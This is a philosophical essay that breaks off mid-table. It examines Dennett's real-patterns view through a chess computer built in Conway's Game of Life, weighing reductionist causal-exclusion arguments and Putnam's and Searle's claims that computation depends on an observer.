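In a footnote, Dennett applied the idea to machines. Two people could agree exactly about everything a device will do, but take it to be two different Turing machines. Each thinks the device sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which steps are errors. Dennett held that the question of which machine it really is has no answer. The same could happen on the Life grid, because the rule determines the state of every future cell but not which states are mistakes.

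It isn't clear how often such ties occur. McCarthy expected hardly any, and compared the problem to a cryptogram, which could in theory have two solutions but almost never does unless it is very short. Dennett seems to have agreed, since he called equally good rivals most improbable in a 1994 self-portrait, which Benzon (2018) quotes in *Dan Dennett on Patterns (and Ontology)*. A full game of chess is like a long cryptogram, because its moves take thousands of bits to record and have to be legal and mostly sensible. Indeterminacy about whether the grid is playing chess is therefore much less likely than indeterminacy about finer points, such as whether an odd move was a blunder or a gamble.

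### Engel's objection

The French philosopher Pascal Engel thought that the notion of a pattern was too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes. Dennett had distinguished good abstract objects, which are useful to science, from worthless ones. Centres of gravity are good, while the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost is worthless. In *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, Engel (1995) argues that "useful" could mean either that a concept predicts well or that it fits an independent reality. Only the second meaning would make Dennett a realist, and comparing beliefs to centres of gravity does not settle which he means.

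Engel did defend Dennett against one charge, raised by John Haugeland, that patterns might exist only in our recognition of them, like a face in a cloud. Dennett means that a pattern is recognisable in principle, and the test is that the data are not random.

Engel's main complaint is about the link between mental and physical patterns. If patterns of belief correspond regularly to physical patterns, there should be laws connecting the two, and then the mental looks reducible to the physical after all. If there are no laws, the match looks like a coincidence. Dennett insisted that a predictive pattern has causal powers, but Engel thought this made the question more pressing, since the physical pattern already seems to cause the same behaviour. He wrote that an objective counterpart to our patterns must be intelligible and not just a brute fact.

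The Life chess machine meets this demand better than a human brain does. Its builder can explain why a certain word in memory goes with a certain move, down through the compiler, the circuits and the gliders. The match is systematic, so it is no coincidence, but it yields no general law about chess moves and cells because a machine with another design would store the same move differently. Engel's dilemma leaves out this possibility. Nobody has nearly as complete an account for people, so his complaint still has force there.

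### Is usefulness enough?

The usefulness of the chess description depends on who is using it. Working through ten million processor cycles by hand would be a huge task, but an ordinary laptop can do it in less than a second. An observer with a copy of the program could run it and predict the next move exactly, without supposing that anything is trying to win. If the player is real only because the chess description helps people who lack such a copy, it seems to be a product of their ignorance.

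Dennett had addressed a similar worry in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), in a passage that Engel quotes. Martians with unlimited powers of calculation watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. Dennett argued that they have still missed something real unless they see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. The observer with the laptop is in the same position. Running the program shows which move will appear, but not that a differently written program in a differently built machine would probably have played the same move because it is the best one.

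This reply is stronger than the appeal to convenience. The argument is now that the pattern is real because it would stay the same if many of the details were different, which is true no matter who is watching.

The philosopher of physics David Wallace gives the name "Dennett's Criterion" to the principle that a pattern is real if theories that include it explain well and predict reliably. But in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) asks what the word "real" adds, since a scientist who calls the useful patterns real will do the same science as one who merely uses them.

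Wallace answers by starting from mathematical structure and leaving the question of what exists until afterwards. Physicists can derive the equation for the flow of a fluid in a sealed box from the laws for its roughly 10^24 atoms, at least approximately and under suitable conditions. The derivation is mathematical, and convenience matters only when people choose words such as "fluid" and "density" for the structure they have found. On this view, fluids exist because talk of fluids is the best description of a structure that is really there. Atoms and electrons exist in the same sense, since they too are patterns in something deeper. Wallace tentatively extends this to beliefs and concludes that they are as real as fluids.

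This is convincing for the lower levels of the Life chess machine. It is a mathematical fact that Rendell's cells go through the steps of a Turing machine, just as it is a fact that atoms in bulk flow like a fluid. It is less convincing for the chess player. Nobody can derive "it will make the best move" from the cells, because for most programs that is false. One can derive at most that the program often plays well, and the mathematics does not settle how often it must do so to count as trying to win.

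### Stricter criteria

Don Ross and James Ladyman have tried to make the criterion less dependent on the observer. Under their 2007 definition, a real pattern must be projectible, which means that it continues to hold in data beyond those in which someone first found it. It must also be indispensable, which means that its encoding has less logical depth than the bit map and that no physically possible device could make the same projections from another real pattern of lower logical depth. Logical depth is roughly the computing time needed to produce something from its shortest description.

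Abel Suñé and Manolo Martínez agree with the aim but think that the definition misses it. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez describe a model in which redundant patterns slip through. They propose a simpler test based on Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string S, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. K(S|T) is the length of the shortest such program when it may also use another string, T. The difference is the amount of information that T carries about S:

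I(S:T) = K(S) − K(S|T)

Someone who knows that a string repeats 01 half a million times learns nothing more from being told that half its digits are 1s. That second regularity is redundant, and a good criterion should leave it out.

A test that counts only description length has a problem in Life. Given the first generation and the rule, a very short program prints the entire history of the grid, so gliders and chess moves add almost no information and would all be redundant by that test. The chess player can pass only if computing time also counts, because the short program needs more than 10^29 steps to reach the next move. Ross and Ladyman's use of logical depth, which measures computing time, is therefore an advantage, whatever the faults of their exact definition.

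In *Really Real Patterns*, Tyler Millhouse (2021) looks at the interpretation instead of the data. He argues that a physical system really has a pattern when a short program can compute the faithful interpretation of it. According to a Santa Fe Institute summary, the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

With the move code from the previous section, a short program can decode the chess computer's moves, and the program stays the same size however long the game lasts. Someone who claimed to see a chess game in a patch of random flickering would need a list pairing each state of the patch with the desired move. For a game of 80 moves, at sixteen bits each, the list would hold at least 1,280 bits, and every further move would need another entry. The list would supply all the information about the game. By Millhouse's criterion, the machine has the pattern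 but the flickering doesn't. This supports Dennett's conclusion better than his own appeal to brevity does, because it answers the suspicion that an observer could find a chess player anywhere.

Two of these philosophers helped edit the first book on the subject, *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (Millhouse, Petersen and Ross), which collects applications to physics, biology and economics, along with some dissent. The most radical dissenter is James McAllister, who thinks that all these criteria fail. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) points out that any set of data can be written as the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder. Scientists exploit this by treating one pattern in the data as noise when they study another. In measurements of sea level, for example, oceanographers find a bulge of about twenty kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to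 the Earth's rotation, a difference of some 150 metres between Iceland and Sri Lanka, caused by uneven gravity, and a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal.

McAllister then argues against both of Dennett's tests, compression and projectibility. He argues that which pattern compresses the data best depends on the noise, so a change in unrelated causes can make a bogus pattern compress the data better than a genuine one. Every pattern also recurs in new data with some level of noise, so a test of projectibility would need a cut-off, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

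That would make the chess player real, but no more real than a game read into random flickering. The argument about compression is good, at least against treating the most economical description as the only true one. The argument about projectibility is weaker, because chance is a cut-off that nobody has to choose. Someone who follows the Life chess machine's moves can predict the next one better than chance, which isn't possible with the imaginary game in the flickering.

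New data also matter because a description might fit one recorded game by capturing features that are accidental to it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which applies Dennett's idea to neural networks, therefore treats compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since the regularity must also persist across different sets of data from the same system. To test this in the chess machine, an observer would put other positions into its memory and check whether it still finds good moves. Dennett's observer watches a single game and has not run this test.

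Ladyman still holds that to be is to be a real pattern, but in *Patterns All The Way Up* he now has doubts about Life as a model of nature. Life's grid has a guaranteed bottom level that fixes everything else, and nobody knows whether nature has one. Life also offers only one kind of evidence, since a glider can be detected only in the cells. Physicists finally accepted atoms when quite different methods of counting them gave the same number, and temperature can be detected in many separate ways. Ladyman adds that the cells do not genuinely interact and that gliders do not genuinely cause anything, because the mechanism that makes the system work is hidden in whatever is running the grid.

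## The case that only the cells are real

Ladyman's doubt about gliders is part of a wider reductionist position about Life, which holds that only the cells cause anything on the grid, and that gliders, machine states and chess moves are just names for what the cells do. Unlike Ladyman, the reductionist assumes that cells act on one another.

### Doing without gliders

A computer program that runs Life needs only the rule and a list of the cells that are on. Adding information about gliders would not make its results more accurate. The rule leaves nothing out because people wrote it to define Life, whereas a physicist can always wonder whether the known laws of nature are incomplete.

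The cells also never move. Dennett asked whether gliders really move or only appear to, like images on a screen, and the reductionist answers that they only appear to. "There is a glider here" means that five particular cells are on, in one of the arrangements in the glider's cycle, and the cells around them are off. "The glider moved" means that the same arrangement appears in neighbouring cells four generations later.

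The same method works for chess. A finite grid has finitely many possible arrangements, so one could in principle define "the machine evaluated the reply" by listing every arrangement in which this is true. The list would be far too long to write out, but the reductionist regards that as a practical difficulty.

The reductionist can admit that the patterns are objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a one-dimensional automaton that usually turns a whole row white if it started with more white cells, and black if it started with more black ones. James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell used an algorithm to find regular regions in its behaviour, with boundaries that travel along the row like particles. Calculations about the particles alone can predict the final colour without updating any cells, so these patterns do not depend on a viewer's taste. But the encyclopedia adds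 that objective patterns are not automatically new basic ingredients of the world, since it may still be possible to define them in terms of cells.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, writing about minds and brains, went further and argued that higher-level events cause nothing if they are distinct from the physical events beneath them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this exclusion problem the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental causes are distinct from physical ones even though behaviour always has a sufficient physical cause.

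The argument also applies to the chess machine. Suppose that, in the small tree described earlier, the machine has just given the reply to move B a value of 2. It compares this with 3, the value of A, and keeps A as its best move. Did the evaluation cause the cells that store the best move to keep encoding A?

1. The evaluation is not the same thing as the state of the cells at that moment, because a different arrangement of cells could have carried out the same evaluation.
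2. The evaluation supervenes on the cells, so it could not have been different unless some cells had been different.
3. The state of all the cells at that moment, together with the rule, is sufficient for the result.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at once and either would have killed him.
5. The result in the best-move cells is not overdetermined in this way.

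It follows that the state of the cells caused the result and the evaluation did not.

In Life, the sufficiency of the cells follows directly from the rule, whereas a critic can question whether physics supplies a sufficient cause for everything a human body does. The claim that an effect cannot have two sufficient causes is easier to attack. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's reason for it, that two independent sufficient causes would overdetermine the effect, which seems absurd. But the evaluation and the cells are not independent. When two gunmen fire at the same target, either could miss while the other hits, but nobody can remove the evaluation and leave every cell as it was. Kim's defenders can answer that if the evaluation depends on the cells so completely, it adds nothing of its own.

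One could also say that this particular evaluation was the same thing as this particular activity of the cells. On this view, the evaluation did cause the result, because the cells did. A reductionist can accept this, since there is still nothing on the grid but cells.

The argument also applies to the cells. When Life runs on a laptop, the cells supervene on the laptop's transistors, and the state of the transistors is sufficient for whatever appears on the screen. By the same reasoning, the transistors exclude the cells, and the atoms exclude the transistors. Every actual Life grid runs on some physical system, although the reductionist can imagine a grid with nothing underneath it.

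### Making a difference

Some readers of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett's view left beliefs with no causal power. Dennett replied in a footnote that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of the right sort has found a causal power, which people can test by manipulating variables. His example is a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign, which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering.

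But prediction alone is not enough. Suppose the chess machine copies its chosen move to a display and then updates the stored board from the original word in memory. We could predict the new board perfectly from the display, but altering the display would not change the board. Dennett's reply therefore works only if it emphasizes manipulation over prediction.

The philosopher James Woodward developed this idea into a general account of causation. An intervention changes one variable while holding the rest fixed, and one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. By this standard, the evaluation is a cause, because changing the stored value of B from 2 to 9 would make B replace A.

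List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, use a related idea to answer Kim directly. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause does and would not have occurred without it. The exact state of the cells fails this test. If one extra cell had been on in an empty corner of the grid, it would have gone off in the next generation without turning on any others. The machine would still have kept A, even though the state of the grid would have been different.

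"The machine evaluated the reply at 2" is also a little too specific, since the machine would have kept A if the value had been 1. The value being no higher than 3 made the difference. List and Menzies conclude that higher-level and lower-level causes exclude each other in some cases but not in others, and that one version of the exclusion principle supports the independence of some higher-level causes.

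This reply depends on which alternatives we consider. In the glider diagram at the start, turning off the topmost cell in generation 0 leaves four cells, which become a motionless ring of six within three generations. If that glider was carrying part of the value of B, changing one cell could wreck the machine. So when we ask what would have happened if B had been worth 9, we have to imagine a working machine that contains a 9, even though this means changing many cells. A reductionist may object that only our interest in chess makes this the relevant alternative.

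Kim's defenders also answer that causing something means producing it, not just making a difference to it. This is much less convincing in Life than in physics, because nothing passes from one Life cell to another. The rule only specifies which state follows each arrangement of neighbours. Saying that three live neighbours turned a cell on means little more than that it would have stayed off with only two. If that kind of dependence is enough to make cells causes, the evaluation seems to be a cause too. Otherwise, the cells cause nothing either, as Ladyman holds.

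### Virtual machines

Software engineers routinely talk about higher-level causes. They call a running word processor or operating system a virtual machine, and they explain a crash by what happened in the software. In *Supervenience and Implementation* (1998), the philosopher Aaron Sloman argues that virtual machines have causal powers even though the physical machines that implement them have no causal gaps. In *Virtual Machines and the Metaphysics of Science*, he adds that hardware and software together maintain a network of causal relationships between physical and virtual things.

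Designs for Life computers include this network. The builder's exact spacing and the eaters ensure that the higher value replaces the lower one, whatever the two numbers are. The rule of Life alone does not guarantee this, since most arrangements of cells do not compare values.

John Pollock (2007), in *What am I?*, notes that many standard arguments about minds have exact counterparts for virtual machines, and warns against drawing wild conclusions from them. A computer file, he writes, "is not made of epiphenomenal ectoplasm". If the exclusion argument shows that the chess machine's evaluation did nothing, it also shows that no email program has ever sent an email. A reductionist can accept this and say that engineers, too, are using shorthand. The comparison makes the reductionist's position look harder to accept, but it does not show which premise of Kim's argument is false.

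### What computability implies about cells

In *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions* (2007), the computer scientist Russ Abbott agrees with the reductionist about causes. He says gliders do nothing, because only the rule turns cells on and off. But he argues that facts about Turing machines still have consequences for cells.

His example is the halting problem, which asks for a general method of telling whether a given Turing machine will ever stop. No such method exists. Suppose somebody had a method for telling whether any given Life pattern will eventually become stable. They could build any Turing machine out of cells so that the pattern becomes stable only if the machine stops, and then apply the method. This would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists for Life patterns either.

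Abbott calls this downward entailment, in contrast to downward causation, in which a higher level would act on a lower one. The halting problem does not make any cell break the rule. Its undecidability does not limit what we can know about the chess machine's next move, since a search to a fixed depth always ends. But downward entailment also happens on a smaller scale. For example, the facts that 2 is less than 3 and that the circuit subtracts correctly together entail which state certain cells will be in after it compares the two numbers.

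Abbott also claims that such laws cannot be derived from the rule, which is too strong. The proof that Life can contain Turing machines starts from the rule, and the rest is mathematics that would be true in any world. He is more persuasive about what he calls the reductionist blind spot. Someone limited to talking about cells cannot state the theorem, because it is about Turing machines in general. A list of cell arrangements might replace "the machine evaluated the reply" on one finite grid, but no finite list covers every Turing machine somebody could build.

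### Closed levels

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives exact conditions for how independent a level must be before we can say that it has causes of its own. Its everyday example is a computer running the instruction c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, but not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

Let X be the history of all the cells, and let Z be a higher-level history that one can work out from X, such as the changing contents of the machine's memory. The definitions also use a minimal predictor, which groups together past histories that give the same forecast.

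- Z is informationally closed if the past of Z predicts the future of Z as well as the past of X does. In symbols, I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), where I measures how much one thing tells us about another.
- Z is causally closed if we get matching groups whether we sort past histories of Z or past histories of X by what they predict about Z. Every difference between cells that matters to the future of Z then already shows up in Z.
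- Z is computationally closed if we can get its minimal predictor by merging groups in the minimal predictor for X.

Rosas and colleagues prove that a level is informationally closed exactly when it is causally closed. If the level can be read off from the current state of the cells, either kind of closure also implies computational closure, but computational closure does not imply the other two. The review *Emergence* (2025) explains causal closure in terms of control. On its account, changing a program reliably controls the hardware, whatever the individual electrons do.

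Two simple automata from the paper show how little closure can amount to. Each is a ring of cells. Under rule 150, a cell comes on if an odd number of cells are on among itself and its two neighbours. Under rule 60, it comes on if exactly one of itself and its left-hand neighbour is on. With five cells:

```
          rule 150              rule 60
start     1 0 0 0 0   1 on      1 0 0 0 0   1 on
step 1    1 1 0 0 1   3 on      1 1 0 0 0   2 on
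step 2    1 0 1 1 0   3 on      1 0 1 0 0   2 on
```

Let Z record only whether the number of on cells is odd or even. Under rule 150 an odd number stays odd and an even number stays even, so Z is closed (its current value determines its next one) and keeps one bit of information about the starting state. Under rule 60 the number is always even after the first step, so Z is still closed, but it keeps no information about the starting state and leaves nothing to compute.

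To apply the definitions to the Life chess machine, we consider only starting arrangements that are working machines, with a chess position in memory and no debris nearby. Because Life is deterministic, the present state of a closed level must then determine its future states exactly.

| What Z records | Is it closed? |
|---|---|
| Everything in memory and the processor, once per cycle | Yes, because this fixes the contents one cycle later |
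| The board and whose turn it is, once per move | Yes, if the program uses only these to choose a move |
| Only the word for the best move, once per cycle | No, because changes to it depend on values stored elsewhere |

The player who is trying to win is harder to classify. The sequence of board positions may be closed, but "it will play the best move" is a guess about how one position leads to the next. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) gives a way to measure how accurate such a guess is. We can run the cells for one move and then read the board, or read the board first and then apply the proposed higher-level law. The difference between the two results is the closure error. This error is zero for the processor's instructions, but "it will play the best move" has an error whenever the program blunders. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) adds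 the requirement that a higher-level state contain enough information about the cells to stand in for them. Dennett's observer also needs this information to predict a glider stream from a chess move.

The machine's levels are also closed only when the grid is free of stray patterns. If a stray glider is heading for the processor, someone could predict the breakdown from the cells but not from the contents of memory. A lookup table that produced the same moves would have the same closed level of board positions, so closure at that level cannot show that a machine searches.

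Rosas and colleagues say that a causally closed level contains all the causes of its own future. They warn that this is only a best guess when we can observe only part of a system, but in Life we can see every cell. But the cells are also a closed level, so a reductionist can grant that the contents of memory are enough to predict and control the machine and still say that it is the cells that do the causing.

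### Does a closed level add anything?

Work since 2024 has examined where closed levels come from and whether they contribute anything. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) proves that symmetries can produce closed levels. If a system's behaviour stays the same under certain changes, such as rotations, then a level that ignores those changes is informationally closed. Rosas tested this on networks of 400 simulated neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. The current state of levels based on the symmetries predicted their state 250 steps later much better than was the case for random groupings of the same size.

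Life has symmetries, since its rule treats left and right, and up and down, alike. Turning the whole grid through a right angle gives an equally good chess machine. But these symmetries don't explain why chess positions form a closed level. They form one because of how the builder arranged the circuits.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, requires more than consistency between levels. A higher level contributes something only if its causes are more sufficient or more necessary for their effects than the causes below. Hoel works with abstract systems, but the idea is easy to try on one of the smallest patterns in Life, a row of three cells that becomes a column and then a row again. A lone cell far away goes off at once and has no effect:

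```
now                            next generation
row                            column
row and a lone cell            column
column                         row
column and a lone cell         row
```

Each of the four grids fully determines the next one, so its sufficiency is 1. Necessity is 1 minus the chance of getting the same effect without that cause. If we rule out the plain row, one of the three remaining grids still leads to a column, so the necessity of the row is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If we ignore the lone cell, only two states remain, row and column, and each is both sufficient and necessary for the other. Hoel's score is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, so it rises from 2/3 to 1.

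On this measure, a higher level can have a causal advantage even in a world with an exact rule. But all of the gain comes from including grids with an irrelevant cell among the alternatives. Without those grids, both levels score 1. A reductionist can reasonably say that the score measures how much useless detail the higher level leaves out.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested how well more than thirty measures can tell a correct higher-level account of a system from a wrong one. They built ten systems for which they knew the correct account, and made faulty versions of each account. One system was the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, described in terms of transistors, logic gates and instructions. Only measures based on interventions reliably detected the faults, and only if the interventions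 also disturbed parts that the account treats as irrelevant. Good predictions and a short description were not enough to show that an account was correct. This counts against inferring causal power directly from predictive success, and supports Dennett's remark about manipulation.

Life would be a hard case for such a test. Turning on random cells in the empty space around the machine could send gliders into its circuits, so a correct account of the machine has to include the condition that this space stays empty, even though it looks irrelevant to the chess. Méloux and colleagues also admit that a contrived enough way of matching cells to higher-level states could still pass the test.

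### What remains in dispute

The reductionist is right that Life contains no extra forces or laws. None of the replies to Kim requires a cell to do anything the rule does not already determine. The statement that the higher value replaces the lower one is true because of the rule and how the builder arranged the cells.

Whether higher-level things exist is a separate question from whether they cause anything. Abbott, in *Emergence Explained*, holds that higher-level entities are real but that their interactions always reduce to basic forces, while Sloman thinks that virtual machines are real and also have effects. Their disagreement about causes depends largely on what causation is. If one thing causes another when intervening on the first would change the second, then the machine's evaluation of the reply is as much a cause as the state of any cell. A reductionist who denies this needs a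 stricter notion of causation that the cells satisfy and the evaluation does not, and the rule of Life doesn't supply one.

The argument from definitions doesn't show that gliders are unreal, either. A definition of "glider" in terms of cells explains what a glider is, and cells are often arranged that way. Someone who still says there are no gliders must mean that an arrangement of cells is not a thing in its own right. That is a general claim about what exists, and no discovery about Life would settle it.

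## The case that computation depends on an observer's interpretation

Dennett and the reductionist both assume that the Life chess machine runs a chess program, and disagree only about whether this is anything more than what the cells do. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle questioned that assumption. Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object, even a rock, runs every program of a certain kind. The chess machine would then compute, but so would every other ordinary object. Searle argued in 1990 that nothing runs a program except relative to somebody who interprets it that way, so the chess machine would compute only for an observer.

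### Putnam's construction

Putnam's argument is about finite-state automata, abstract machines with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the state following each one. A chess computer with limited memory is such a machine, if we count every possible content of its memory and processor as a separate state. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the main steps. They are roughly these:

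1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Light and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages, s1 to s7. Each stage is the collection of exact states that the rock passes through in that minute.
3. Choose any automaton, such as one that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
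4. Let *a* mean "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and let *b* mean "in s2, s4 or s6".
5. The rock then goes through *abababa*, exactly as the automaton requires.

Putnam's argument would work equally well with a different object or automaton. He was attacking the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that theory implies that rocks have minds.

### Four generations as four steps of a chess program

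The same trick works in Life. The five cells on the left below are the R-pentomino, a pattern that grows irregularly for more than a thousand generations before it settles.

```
  0        1        2        3

....     ....     ..#.     .##.
..##     .###     .##.     .###
.##.     .#..     #..#     #..#
..#.     .##.     .##.     .##.
```

An observer can label the four generations as a run of the correct chess program on the small tree described earlier, or of the faulty program that chose B:

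| Generation | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A is worth 3 | A is worth 5 |
| 1 | B is worth 2 | B is worth 9 |
| 2 | A is worth more | B is worth more |
| 3 | Play A | Play B |

All four arrangements are different, so no arrangement needs two labels from the same program, and the labels come in the right order. If a program returns to an earlier state, one label can cover several generations. For instance, "White to move" could cover generations 0 and 2, and "Black to move" could cover generations 1 and 3.

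By Putnam's standard, the R-pentomino has now run two chess programs that recommend opposite moves, and all the chess came from the labels. The online essay *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* argues that a list of whole numbers would work equally well, since step 1 of any program can be matched to the number 1, step 2 to the number 2, and so on.

### Searle on syntax and physics

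Searle (1990) gave a similar example in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program.

Searle traced the problem to the definition of a computer. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so it can be made only from materials that produce that effect. But a computer can be made of almost anything, as long as somebody can assign 0s and 1s to its states. Syntax is the arrangement of symbols that a program works on. Searle concluded that, unlike physical features such as mass, syntax exists only relative to an observer who treats certain physical events as symbols.

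Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation, which required the right causal relations among the states, could probably exclude the wall. He thought this would not help, because even a real computer's states are symbols only to someone who interprets them that way. Preston points out in a commentary that Searle considered this argument more fundamental than the one about the wall. Searle compared computers to chairs. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if somebody used or regarded them as chairs.

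Searle also thought that a program still depends on an observer when it is broken into simpler operations. A machine may multiply 6 by 8 by repeated addition, and add by changing 0s and 1s. Defenders of computation often admit that the multiplication is only an observer's description but insist that the machine really manipulates 0s and 1s. Searle replied that the 0s and 1s depend on an observer for the same reason.

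Life is an awkward case for this reply, because being on or off is the only property a cell has. If the grid is a mathematical object, its cells are on or off by definition, and no observer has to assign those states. Searle could still say that a grid on a laptop consists of voltages that somebody reads as cells, and that even in the mathematical grid, the rule of Life does not make any stream of gliders represent the number 3.

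### Moves the machine could have made

Chalmers thinks that Putnam's labels leave out most of what it takes to run a program. An automaton's table specifies what the machine would do in each state, however it got there, including states it never enters. The rock went from *a* to *b*, but it might have gone into some other state if a warm hand had touched it. The labels also don't cover states that the automaton did not enter on this run.

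The first complaint has little force in Life, because on an otherwise empty grid, generation 0 of the R-pentomino always leads to generation 1. The second complaint is much more damaging. The labels match only a trace, the series of states that the program goes through on one run. If B had been worth 9 and A still worth 3, the correct program would have played B, but the labels do not pick out any arrangement of cells in which the program gives B a value of 9, let alone one that leads to "play B". In the Life chess machine, by contrast, changing the stored value of B to 9 would make B replace A.

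Chalmers found Putnam's argument surprisingly easy to repair. The system needs a clock, a part that runs reliably through a series of states without repeating any, and a dial, a part that stays in whichever of its many states it is set to. On the Life grid, a glider crossing empty space is a clock. A block, a motionless square of four cells, can be a dial if it is out of the glider's way, with its position as the setting. If the block is in one position, the observer labels the glider's journey as a run in which B is worth 2. If it is in another, the observer labels the journey as a run in which B is worth 9. With enough positions, there is a label for every state of the program and every statement about what would happen next is true, so the glider and block, nine cells in total, run a chess program.

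This works only for programs that take no input. A program that waits for an opponent's move can continue in many ways, while the glider can continue in only one. But Chalmers showed how to extend the method to a system that records its inputs. Each sequence of inputs leaves a different record, and the observer labels each record with the state that the program would have reached. For example, a device that prints 0 whatever anyone types would, if it had a dial and recorded its inputs, count as running a program that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. Similarly, a machine that found its chess moves without searching could count as running a search program if it had a dial and recorded its opponent's moves.

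### Separate parts

To exclude such cases, Chalmers describes a program's state as a combination of components, such as the value of A, the value of B and the best move so far. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and every combination of their values must lead to the right result.

The Life chess machine meets this condition. On the Lisp machine's processor, the values of A and B each take up a 16-bit word, which allows more than four billion combinations, and the same subtraction circuit handles them all. The glider and the block do not meet the condition because, although they are two regions, each chess label applies to the pair as a whole. No region contains the value of B, so nobody can change it without also changing the value of A.

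An observer could still cheat in principle if every component kept a record of what all the components were doing at every step, because the observer could then label the records. With three components, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. An endless Life grid has room for this, but even at Life's top speed of one cell per generation, the pattern would need more than 10^23 generations to grow that large. That is over ten million times as long as the estimate for a whole chess move on the Lisp machine, and it covers only the first 100 of the ten million processor cycles. Chalmers would still like to exclude such systems in principle, perhaps by requiring the same mechanism to underlie every transition of a given kind, but he leaves this problem open.

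His condition may also be too strict, because real programs often move a value from one place in memory to another. He suggests handling this in two stages. First, the hardware has to implement an abstract machine whose components occupy fixed regions. The relation between that machine and the program is then purely mathematical. This fits the Lisp machine well, because each word of the processor's memory has a fixed place on the grid and the compiler relates those words to the program.

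### Does it matter what would have happened?

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop answers Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This challenges Dennett's example because his machine plays against itself without input, so its whole history is a single trace, and a film of the grid would have the same one. The machine and the film differ only in what would have happened if something had changed.

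Suppose somebody disables a circuit that the machine happens not to need in a particular game. The machine plays the same moves, but on Chalmers's account it no longer implements the whole program. An engineer who found the fault would likewise say that the machine can no longer run the program properly and was lucky with the positions that came up. Chalmers mentions that Tim Maudlin has raised the same question about conscious experience, where it is harder to believe that an idle part could make a difference.

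### Parts with a function

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account also requires a physical system that computes to be a mechanism with the function of computing, as Oron Shagrir explains in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022). The Life chess machine's gates, memory cells and reading circuits each have a function in processing signals, while the cells of the R-pentomino have no function.

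But it isn't obvious where the functions in a Life pattern come from. If they come from the builder, then an exact copy of the chess machine that formed by chance on an endless random grid wouldn't compute, because nobody built it for a purpose, even though it would play the same moves for the same reasons. Whether something computes would then depend on its origin, just as a perfect copy of an El Greco painting is still not by El Greco. Searle would also object that observers assign functions too. *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically* raises a more general doubt, that the idea of a mechanism is neither fundamental nor general enough to explain what makes something a physical computer.

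One clear advantage of the requirement is that it explains mistakes, because a circuit whose function is to subtract can still subtract badly.

### Simple interpretations

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), Millhouse proposes a test that does not depend on a builder. He treats an interpretation as a pair of translations. One turns states of the physical system into states of the abstract machine, and the other turns inputs to the machine into interventions on the system. Any true statement about how the machine would respond to an input must have a true counterpart about the system. Millhouse then favors the simplest of the rival interpretations, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

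For the chess machine, short programs can do both translations. The second might turn "put a knight on f3" into a change to the cells that store part of one word of memory.

The R-pentomino, like the random flickering described earlier, needs an ever longer list of labels. For a long game, a shorter interpretation would include a chess program that counts the generations and works out the right label for each. But then the interpretation would compute all the chess moves, and the cells would only mark the passing generations. Millhouse's comparison reveals this because it measures the length of an interpretation against the complexity of the machine that somebody claims to have found, and here the interpretation is about as complex as the whole chess program.

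David Joslin objected that genuine computers need complicated interpretations too, because features such as virtual memory scatter a program's data. Millhouse replies in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* that Joslin overstates this complexity. Millhouse also describes implementation as a matter of degree, so there may be no exact point at which an interpretation becomes too contrived. The chess machine and the R-pentomino differ so much in how contrived their interpretations are that the lack of an exact point hardly matters here.

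These tests don't have to show that most objects compute nothing. Shagrir distinguishes the claim that every object implements every automaton from the much weaker claim that every object implements some automaton. The weaker claim is harmless, because a motionless block in Life implements a one-state machine without being a chess player.

### One gate, two functions

A different problem survives all this. In the glider circuit described earlier, the output contains a glider only if both inputs do. If a glider stands for 1, this is an AND gate. If a glider stands for 0 and a gap stands for 1, the same gate computes OR:

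```
input A   input B   output     glider = 1    glider = 0

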